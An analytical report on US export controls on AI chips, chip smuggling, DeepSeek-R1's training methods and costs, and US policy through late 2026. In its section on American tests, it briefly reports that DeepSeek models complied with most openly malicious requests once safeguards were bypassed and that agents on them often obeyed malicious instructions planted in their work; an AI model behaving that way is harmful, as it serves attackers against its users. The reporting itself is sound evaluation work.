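| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

BIS had meant the 2022 rule to stop chips like the A100, and the A800 defeated that purpose. When BIS revised the rule in 2023, it deliberately left room for weaker chips such as the H20, which has only 15% of the H100's TPP. For training large models, the revision worked about as BIS had intended.

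The 2023 export rule worked less well for running models than for training them. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to read the active parameters from memory for every token, so memory speed often limits it more than processor speed. Neither of the 2023 tests covered memory. Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the standard H100, and restored its links to full speed because BIS had dropped the link test. Nvidia reportedly sold about a million H20s in China in 2024. BIS had written the thresholds to catch chips "useful for training", at a time when nearly everyone thought of computing power in terms of training. Reasoning models such as R1 then made the computation spent on answers far more valuable.

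### Smugglers, Huawei and memory

Smuggling grew after the 2023 rule ended legal sales of the near-equivalent chips. The rule's limits were harder to get around legally, which made breaking the law more profitable. By early 2024, according to CSIS's industry sources, large operations were moving H100s into China. Journalists at The Information, a technology news site, interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. Some smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other machines, so that inspectors would find the numbers they expected. BIS had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million to police all US exports of goods with both civilian and military uses.

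Officials were also worried about Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, which designs its own Ascend AI chips. These chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it quickly with data. Chinese manufacturers were only beginning to produce HBM, so restricting its sale was another possible way to limit China's AI chip production. In December 2024 BIS required licences to sell advanced HBM anywhere in China. Selling HBM already mounted on a permitted chip, such as the H20, remained legal.

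The plan had leaked to Bloomberg in August. According to industry sources quoted by CSIS, Huawei used the four-month delay to buy enough memory for at least a year's production, mostly from Samsung and possibly through shell companies. CSIS calls the delay "an egregious failure with strategic consequences". It is harder to excuse than the loophole that allowed the A800, because BIS had cited the risk of stockpiling as its reason for acting without notice in 2022.

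The second correction aimed at Huawei concerned TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that also makes Nvidia's chips. The United States had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, and officials believed the ban was holding, but Huawei evaded it by ordering through shell companies. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies (a die is the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits) and that all of them had reached Huawei. Huawei's better chip, the 910C, uses two dies, and about three quarters of these chips survive assembly, so 2 million dies would yield about 750,000 chips. Each reportedly has about 60% of an H100's performance when running models, so together they would match about 450,000 H100s for that purpose. These totals come from unnamed sources and depend on several rounded figures. DeepSeek reportedly found the 910C unattractive for training.

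The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with what the industry calls the foundry rule, after the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) dates the rule's publication to 16 January 2025. Previously, a foundry could largely rely on what a customer said about a design. Under the rule, it had to presume that an advanced chip was a restricted AI chip, unless the designer was on an approved list or a trusted company confirmed that the chip had too few transistors to be one. CSIS expected the rule to stop shell companies, but warned that an approved designer might be tempted to order on Huawei's behalf.

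The controls on chipmaking in China worked better than the loss of the TSMC dies suggests. SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer, had been making chips with a 7-nanometre process, the same generation as the A100's, since July 2021. This was before the first of these controls, so BIS acted on a belief that was already too simple, that China could not make such chips. But SMIC could not make them well. A source told CSIS that only about 16 of the 80 Ascend dies on each wafer, the disc of silicon from which manufacturers cut chips, were fully functional. SMIC had bought enough machines for printing circuits before the Netherlands restricted them in 2023, but it lacked American tools for etching, depositing and inspecting the layers of a chip.

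### The AI Diffusion Rule

In October 2024 Sullivan was still describing the controls as narrow. He said in a speech at the Brookings Institution that it would be a mistake to return to the Cold War, when rivals barely traded with each other, as Medill on the Hill's *Sullivan Reiterates De-risking Instead of Decoupling Chinese Trade, Underscores Export Controls* (2024) reported. Three months later, a week before Biden left office, BIS announced a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips.

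Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), a law firm's summary, divides the AI Diffusion Rule into three parts: new controls on chips, with exceptions; a revised scheme for approving data centres; and controls on the weights of the most advanced closed-weight models, whose developers do not publish the weights.

The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States' closest allies could buy almost freely, and countries under American arms embargoes, including China, remained shut out. Most of the world fell in between. Buyers in a middle-tier country without approved status shared a cap of 50,000 GPUs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls*, and a government could double its country's quota through an agreement with Washington. BIS wrote the cap in TPP because chips differ in speed.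 The limit was 790 million TPP, equal to 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each.

The licensing part was mainly a response to chip diversion. Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue by billing address in the company's latest financial year, but only 2% of shipments went there. Much of that gap may be innocent, since multinational companies often pay through Singapore, but sales records alone could not show where the chips had ended up. A worldwide licence requirement would have given BIS that information, but it would also have made buyers in friendly countries apply for permission.

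The controls on weights were the only part of these rules that applied directly to AI models. They covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Executive Order 14110. They addressed a gap in the chip controls, since someone who steals a model's weights doesn't need the chips that trained it. The rule exempted open-weight models such as R1, which DeepSeek released seven days after the announcement.

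Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that BIS, by then under Trump, decided to rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it, so the caps never took effect.

### Efficiency and stockpiles

All the tests in these rules apply to a chip or a country's allowance of chips, not to how much a developer can do with them. Epoch AI estimates, in figures cited by CSIS, that better algorithms and model designs were cutting the compute needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. At that rate, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of about twelve (3^2.25 ≈ 11.8) in the 27 months between the first rule and the AI Diffusion Rule. A training run requiring 12,000 chips in October 2022 would have needed about 1,000 of the same chips by January 2025.

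More efficient methods matter more for one of the controls' two original goals than for the other. Sullivan wanted the United States to keep a lead, and better methods do not shrink a lead if both sides have them. CSIS argues that American companies gain more from efficiency than Chinese ones, because they can apply it to many more chips. BIS's goal in 2022 was to keep China from using AI for particular military purposes. A fixed limit on chips serves that goal less well each year as methods improve, and a fixed compute threshold weakens in the same way.

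Stockpiles were a problem for both goals, because export controls don't affect chips already in China. By mid-2022, before any of the controls, the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent company, owned more than 10,000 A100s. Four other Chinese companies had about as many chips or more, so the five together would have had at least 50,000, twice the number that OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4. Chinese companies then added to their stockpiles by buying A800s and H800s for a year, and DeepSeek later used H800s to train V3.

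BIS could not have learned the size of these stocks from its own licensing records, because chips below the thresholds needed no licence. It wrote in 2023 that its information came from press reports, public comments and the intelligence agencies. It asked the public what Chinese companies could make for themselves, but not how many American chips they already had.

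## What DeepSeek-R1 showed

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1, the strongest model OpenAI then offered to developers. DeepSeek had built R1 from V3, which it trained on 2,048 H800 chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and analysts in Washington were soon arguing over whether the export controls had failed.

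### An open-weight rival to o1

OpenAI had previewed o1, also a reasoning model, in September 2024, but showed users only a summary of its reasoning. DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 as "on par with OpenAI-o1" and published its weights and code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell them. It also released six smaller models that it had trained on R1's answers, and allowed other developers to do the same.

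The company's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), supports the claim of parity more strongly for mathematics and programming than for factual knowledge. The scores below are percentages, except those for Codeforces, a programming contest site that uses ratings similar to those in chess.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (school mathematics competition) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
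| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,134 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* counted 11 scores that DeepSeek gave for both o1 and R1, and found o1 ahead on six. It expected o1 to be slightly better overall, since developers tend to publish the tests on which their models do well. DeepSeek also acknowledged that its training data might include reworded test questions. But R1 scored 78.8% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad held after V3's training data ended, against 43.2% for V3, so memorised answers cannot explain most of the improvement.

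The price attracted as much attention as the scores. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, according to VentureBeat's *Open source DeepSeek R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1*. Epoch AI attributed most of this 27-fold difference to OpenAI's large profit margin and DeepSeek's willingness to sell at close to cost, so it does not mean that R1 took a twenty-seventh of the computation to run.

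### How reinforcement learning produced R1

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results, without giving it examples to copy. DeepSeek began with V3-Base, the version of V3 that had only learned to predict text. At each step it gave the model 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and the model wrote 16 solutions to each. A program compared the final answers with the correct ones, or ran the code on test cases, and gave each solution a reward. DeepSeek then scored each solution relative to its group:

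advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

If four of the 16 solutions are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right solution then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to write the right solutions and less likely to write the wrong ones. To keep training stable, DeepSeek limited how far the model could drift from an earlier version of itself.

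If all 16 solutions fail, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will get at least one right answer in 16 attempts only about 15% of the time, while a model with a 25% chance will do so 99% of the time. The method therefore needs a strong starting model, and Epoch AI thought building one was most of the difficulty.

Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on the AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew longer, and it came to use words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" five to seven times as often as at the start. The reasoning of this model, which DeepSeek called R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore went back to V3-Base, trained it on a few thousand readable solutions and repeated the reinforcement learning with a reward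 for keeping to one language. It then fine-tuned the base model on about 800,000 examples, most of them solutions from the previous stage, and finished with a round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

DeepSeek had published this method and V3's weights, so another developer could try the same thing with hard questions, a program to check the answers and a few hundred chips.

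### The app and Nvidia's share price

Over the weekend of 25 and 26 January, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. This was the largest one-day loss of market value by any American company, more than double the record Nvidia had set the previous September. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 3.1%. Fortune (2025) reported that the US-listed shares of TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, dropped more than 15%.

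Investors feared that if a good model needed so few chips, AI companies would buy fewer of them. Analysts at the investment bank Cantor told clients that companies would buy more, and recommended buying Nvidia. Demand did grow in the following weeks. According to CSIS, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon announced plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in 2025, nearly 50% more than in 2024, and the price of renting H100s from Amazon rose sharply. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to consume more of it overall.

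DeepSeek's service suffered outages, and the company had to stop accepting new users for a time. It blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks it is far more likely that DeepSeek had too few chips to serve everyone who wanted to use the app.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying the run's chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It warned that the sum excluded earlier research and "ablation experiments", in which developers remove or change part of a design to see what it contributes. News reports nevertheless gave the impression that DeepSeek had built its model for less than $6 million.

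The figure also excluded R1. DeepSeek added the cost of the reasoning stage in a later version of its R1 paper:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training run | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: fine-tuning into a chatbot | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: producing R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
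| R1: final model | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Total** | **2,935,000** | **$5,870,000** |

The reasoning stage of DeepSeek-R1's training cost $294,000 and ran on 512 chips for less than 12 days. In early 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the cost at about $1 million.

The total still leaves out salaries, data, failed runs and the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek had also tried out its method on a smaller model, using A100s, before training R1. According to CSIS, the semiconductor consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had spent $1.63 billion on servers alone. That is about 290 times the $5.6 million, but the servers can train many models over several years and also serve users, while the smaller figure is in effect the rent for one successful run. Many people in January 2025 mistakenly compared that rent with an American company's annual budget.

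It is fairer to compare final training runs. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well as V3 or worse. V3 took an eleventh as many hours, on chips weaker than Meta's H100s.

Two independent calculations suggest that DeepSeek did not understate its costs, as some commentators suspected it had. The general formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predict about 2.5 million chip-hours for a model like V3, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. Epoch AI calculated that DeepSeek's chips had reached only about 23% of their rated speed and wondered why the training run had cost so much. Both calculations use DeepSeek's own figure for the amount of training data, which outsiders can't check, although it is similar to the figures for other models of V3's size.

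DeepSeek may also have saved money by training its models on the output of OpenAI's models. OpenAI told the New York Times on 29 January that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had "inappropriately distilled" its models. CSIS considers the evidence quite strong, because DeepSeek's early models often replied "I'm ChatGPT" when people asked what they were. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on ordinary web pages, some of which contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Training on those pages could produce the same reply, so the reply alone does not prove that DeepSeek deliberately distilled OpenAI's models.

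### What was public before 20 January

DeepSeek had hidden very little. By the time of R1's release, anyone could have known the following:

- In May 2024 DeepSeek released V2, which already had the main features that made V3 cheap to train.
- In July 2024 the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed its finances and its shortage of advanced chips in an interview.
- On 20 November 2024 DeepSeek (2024) put a preview of R1 online, claimed that it matched the preview of o1 in mathematics, and promised to publish open models. The Decoder's *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China* covered the announcement.
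- Outside users tested the preview within days. One of them, in the forum thread *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, found it about level with o1-preview at school competition mathematics but worse than the original GPT-4 at understanding a short story.
- In late December 2024 the V3 report gave the $5.576 million figure, the type and number of chips, and scores comparable to GPT-4o's. It also mentioned the R1 models by name.

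The January release added R1's weights, details of its method, a low price and performance on par with the full version of o1. The cost figure that frightened investors was already about a month old. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published by SemiAnalysis, described the story as "not exactly 'new' news" to people who followed the field closely.

So the gap was mainly in how much attention people paid. This is clearer for investors and the public than for officials, since government analysts may have been following DeepSeek all along. BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule a few weeks after the V3 report, too soon for the report to have had much influence on such a long rule. But V2 and the November preview had come out earlier, and both suggested that DeepSeek was close behind the leading American companies.

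### The case against the controls

*DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published by the Washington think tank Brookings two days after Nvidia's fall, argues that scarcity made DeepSeek's engineers more inventive. American companies could always add more chips, so they had less reason to use each one well, while Chinese engineers had to find ways to train good models with fewer chips. Once China can make its own advanced chips, it will have both the hardware and the better methods. On this view, the controls may have sped up the progress they were meant to slow.

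V3's design is the best evidence for this argument. Most of its layers contain 256 specialised sub-networks, called experts, and each token uses only eight of them. This saves computation, but the experts sit on different chips, so the chips have to exchange data constantly. Epoch AI calculated that if all this traffic had gone over the ordinary network between servers, sending the data to the experts would have taken more than 11 days. Returning the results and repeating the exchange when adjusting the parameters could have taken longer than the entire 55-day run. DeepSeek overlapped the communication with calculation and arranged for experts on neighbouring chips to work together. These techniques are particularly valuable on the H800 because its links are slower.

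*Sustaining U.S. AI Leadership*, from the American Action Forum, another Washington think tank, gives more weight to the research, talent and data that AI also depends on, which China has and the United States cannot restrict through export licenses. Strict chip controls also lose American companies foreign customers and some of the revenue that pays for research. These points are reasonable, but the forum wrongly attributes R1's reasoning ability to two open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. DeepSeek trained R1 from its own V3-Base and used Qwen and Llama as starting points for the six smaller models.

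### The case for the controls

Supporters of the controls reply that DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that officials had meant to keep out of China. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) describes allowing sales of the H800 as an early mistake that BIS has since corrected, and adds that High-Flyer bought its A100s before the controls began. Even the corrected rule needed time to work. Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) notes that Nvidia had only recently begun to ship the generation of chips after the H100. The hardware gap would widen as American companies moved to each new generation and Chinese stockpiles aged.

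Liang's interview is the most quoted evidence that the controls hurt Chinese companies. He said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also estimated that the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results. A Chinese founder has an interest in discrediting American controls, and calling them useless would have done that better than admitting that they hurt. But he might also have hoped to get them lifted, and he was speaking six months before R1 made the subject political.

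RAND and CSIS both reject the idea that a shortage of chips helped DeepSeek. Developers everywhere had long been cutting the compute needed for a given result, and V3 was roughly on that trend. If a shortage of chips produced better research, small start-ups would be leading the field. Most experiments fail, so it helps to have enough chips to run many of them. Epoch AI's best guess was that DeepSeek's methods were still less efficient than those of the leading American companies, which is evidence against the claim that the shortage had put it ahead. The comparison is uncertain because the American companies publish much less about their training.

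CSIS also argues that because Nvidia could sell every advanced chip that TSMC made, each chip kept out of China went to another customer, usually an American one. By early 2025, xAI had the largest cluster in the world, with 200,000 H100s.

### Counting DeepSeek's chips

The two sides make different predictions about where DeepSeek's chips came from, but the only detailed count, by SemiAnalysis, relies on anonymous industry sources. SemiAnalysis estimated that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had at least 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 H100s. Of the four, only the H100 had never been legal to sell to China. If the count is right, smuggling supplied at most a sixth of the chips, and the rest came from stockpiling or from sales that the rules allowed. That would support RAND's account of gaps in the rules.

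By total processing performance (TPP), the whole collection equals about 28,000 H100s, a seventh of xAI's cluster. The comparison is rough because TPP doesn't account for memory or link speed, but it fits Liang's complaint. DeepSeek had plenty of chips for one very good training run, but too few to run as many experiments as its rivals or serve a sudden surge of users.

The same count weakens RAND's claim that earlier controls would have made a large difference to V3. The H20, which was still legal, had 15% of the H800's TPP, so DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 H20s to replace its 2,048 H800s. By early 2025 it reportedly owned 30,000. The larger cluster would have been more expensive and harder to run, so the strictest rule in force before 2025 would probably have delayed a model like V3 but not prevented it.

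### What American tests found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the American AI Safety Institute, tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST published the results on 30 September 2025 in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance, so DeepSeek's low price per token no longer made it the cheapest way to complete a task.

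The largest differences were in security. When testers used a common technique to bypass the models' safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Software agents running on it were 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. In its paper, DeepSeek rates R1's built-in safety as moderate and says that its official service adds a separate filter, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without one.

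The Trump administration had ordered the evaluation, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as proof that "American AI dominates". But the results also showed that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, so the American models' clear lead in ability had not stopped developers from adopting the Chinese ones.

CAISI tested a newer open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. For this it borrowed a method from school examinations, which estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together:

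probability that model *i* solves task *j* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability of *i* − difficulty of *j*))

The method scores models on one scale even if they took different sets of tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* places V4 at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, at 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times V4's. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks suggested a gap of only two months, but CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that no developer could have trained on. CAISI's work is also harder to dismiss as propaganda because it reversed its earlier finding on price, reporting that V4 cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

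### How long the American lead was

Epoch AI estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American companies. CAISI put the gap in May 2026 at about eight months. The methods are too different for the extra two months to mean much, and the safest reading is that the lead stayed about the same. It should have shrunk if scarcity was making Chinese developers better, as Brookings argued, and grown if the controls were slowing them more each year, as the Foundation for American Innovation expected. However, the Foundation's forecast extended to 2027, and Washington changed the controls in the meantime.

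Neither estimate shows how long the lead would have been without controls, which is what the two sides disagree about. Both contradict officials' expectation in October 2022 that the controls would set China back by years. An eight-month lead is of some use for one goal of the controls, staying ahead, but it does much less for the other, denying China's armed forces a particular ability, because they can download V4 as easily as anyone else.

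## US policy after DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 to November 2026

President Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and ordered a review of American export controls that day. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, by coincidence. A week later, as Nvidia's shares fell, Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry. Over the next 22 months his administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, allowed them again, offered China a much faster chip, and then restricted the chips that Chinese companies could rent abroad.

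| Date | Change | Chinese access to chips | Main reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Tighter | The chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer |
| May 2025 | BIS stops enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser in third countries | Burden on companies; relations with friendly countries |
| July 2025 | Government promises licences for the H20 | Looser | Trade deal; keeping Chinese developers on American technology |
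| December 2025 | Trump offers China the H200 | Looser | American jobs, manufacturing and security |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review replaces presumed denial for the H200 | Looser | Strengthening the American technology industry |
| November 2026 | Licences for large-scale rental to Chinese companies and for five more countries | Tighter | Chinese companies were getting round the controls through data centres abroad |

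### The committee's letter

Congress gave the first detailed response to R1. On 29 January 2025 the leaders of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), Republican John Moolenaar and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to Michael Waltz, the national security adviser. They rejected the argument that R1 had discredited export controls (Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). They argued that BIS needed to update its rules more often, because DeepSeek had trained its model on the H800, a chip Nvidia had designed to fall outside the 2022 rule.

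They asked Waltz to consider restricting the H20 and other chips suited to inference (running a finished model). They wanted strict licensing for countries such as Singapore unless those countries stopped chips from passing through to China. They also wanted federal agencies to stop buying AI systems based on Chinese models, and asked Waltz to consider keeping such systems out of critical infrastructure.

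The letter mistakenly called the H800 the first chip that Nvidia had designed to avoid the controls; the A800 came first. It also stated that DeepSeek's new model "made extensive use" of the H20, but DeepSeek's papers report training V3 and R1 on H800s. DeepSeek reportedly owned many H20s and may have used them to serve its customers. The H20's fast memory suited it to running reasoning models, whoever had trained them, so the case for restricting it didn't depend on DeepSeek's use of it.

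In a longer report on 16 April, the committee concluded that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China, censored its answers to suit the Chinese Communist Party and had very probably distilled American models. It recommended wider export controls and asked the government to prepare for "strategic surprise" from advanced AI.

### Bans on the DeepSeek app

Several governments restricted DeepSeek's app in the same weeks, mainly out of concern for data security. DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy that it kept users' information on servers in China, where the law can require companies to help the intelligence services. On 30 January 2025 Italy's Garante, which had acted against ChatGPT two years earlier, ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. Texas banned the app from state government devices the next day, and Australia did the same for its federal government on 4 February. Taiwan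 told its public agencies not to use it. South Korea's data protection regulator had new downloads suspended in mid-February and let them resume in late April, after DeepSeek changed its privacy practices.

Most of these bans applied only to government devices, and none depended on how capable R1 was. They also did not restrict the published weights, so a company could run R1 on its own computers, or rent it from an American cloud provider, without sending any data to China.

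The United States took a broader step in October 2026, ordering federal civilian agencies to stop using AI products and services from Chinese companies. The committee had asked for a purchasing ban 21 months earlier. China's Commerce Ministry replied to the order that the country's AI companies provide safe and reliable services, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

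### The H20, banned and allowed again

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia disclosed this on 15 April and expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on chips and orders it could no longer use. Officials did not have to publish a rule first because they notified the company directly. Chinese companies still had time to prepare, and reportedly placed large orders for the H20 after R1's release so that they could run DeepSeek's models.

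The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory speed, its link speed or a combination of the two. This corrected the 2023 tests, which had ignored memory. Of the changes in these two years, the H20 restriction is the most clearly connected to R1, because reasoning models had made the chip more valuable and the committee had cited DeepSeek when it asked for the restriction. But the government's stated reason, the risk that H20s would go into a Chinese supercomputer, had applied equally during the year or so that the chip had already been on sale.

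The ban lasted about three months. On 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, connected the decision to a trade deal over Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed. He also argued that the United States should sell China enough chips to keep its developers dependent on American technology. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. The H20 was as useful for running models as it had been in April, but the trade negotiations and the administration's view of what it could gain from selling had changed.

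On 31 July the CAC, the agency that had written China's chatbot rules, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained features that could track the chip or shut it down remotely. Nvidia denied that it did. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold few of them despite the reversal.

### Dropping the AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. BIS argued that the rule would have burdened American companies with paperwork and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Chip companies and friendly governments had protested against the rule for months. R1 does not seem to have influenced the decision, because the rule capped chip exports to countries other than China and its controls on model weights exempted open-weight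 models.

BIS continued to require licences for sales of advanced chips to China and several dozen other countries, and to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they were, according to the law firm Covington (2026). A data centre company in Malaysia or Singapore that was not Chinese-owned could buy the chips without a licence. Without the worldwide licence requirement, officials had to rely on sales records, tips and the press to learn where chips went.

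BIS had promised to replace the old rule. In February 2026 it sent a follow-up rule to the White House for review, according to *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026), a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News. By July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had told Congress he did not think the old rule was "worth replacing". AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports his view that it would have stymied AI around the world, though he also expected further action on chips.

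### The H200 offer and its conditions

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. The H200 is an H100 with larger and faster memory, and both have a total processing performance of 15,824, which is 6.7 times the H20's. The H800, which BIS had banned in 2023, has the same processing performance but slower links and memory. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits. The administration was therefore comparing the H200 with the newest American chips, whereas the 2023 rule had set a fixed limit.

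BIS put the offer into law with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse applications to sell such chips to China. It would now judge them case by case if a chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These limits are just above AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000 gigabytes per second. The rule made memory speed one of the formal tests, as the H20 restriction had.

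Covington lists nine conditions. An applicant has to:

- show that the chip is already on sale in the United States, and state how many American customers have received;
- show that American buyers will not have to wait longer, and that the exports will not take factory capacity away from chips for them;
- keep the total TPP of its exports to China to half of what it has shipped to American customers for use at home, counting only the same chip;
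- certify that the chips are not for military, nuclear, missile or chemical or biological weapons purposes, and that no military user will have remote access to them;
- describe how the Chinese buyer will screen its own customers;
- identify any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places;
- certify that a buyer offering cloud services will not pass model weights to anyone outside the licence, or let prohibited users reach algorithms trained on the chips;
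- describe the buyer's physical security;
- have an independent American laboratory test the chips, or a sample of them, before export.

Under the third condition, Nvidia could have applied to sell 500,000 H200s to China if it had shipped a million to American customers. Together, those 500,000 chips would have a total processing performance (TPP) of 7.9 billion, ten times the cap that the AI Diffusion Rule would have set for a friendly country in its middle tier.

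Several other conditions depend on what buyers say about themselves. The 2026 rule also works only if sellers and licensing officers can tell civilian from military customers in China, which BIS had doubted was possible in 2022. BIS did not explain why this had become easier.

The laboratory test also gave the government a way to collect money from Nvidia's sales to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States for testing, and a presidential proclamation of 14 January put a 25% tariff on them when they arrive.

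In BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Kessler argued that selling the H200 under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem." The announcement does not mention DeepSeek. If R1 influenced the decision, it did so by strengthening the argument that China already had good developers who would build on Huawei's chips if they could not buy Nvidia's.

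### Beijing hesitates

In January 2026 the Chinese government reportedly told companies that it would block imports of the H200 except in special cases such as university research. By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the chip, reportedly including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia had not delivered any chips to them. Kessler told Congress on 14 July that exports so far were "minimal". He had been pressing his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

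In August, Beijing allowed the first H200 chips into mainland China, for ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside mainland China. Tom's Hardware reported in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* that many were to remain in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them.

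Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia's licensed sales to China reached $2.4 billion in its third quarter. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, that is 80,000 to 96,000 chips. The company then stopped these sales, and on 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that its forecast included no more of them.

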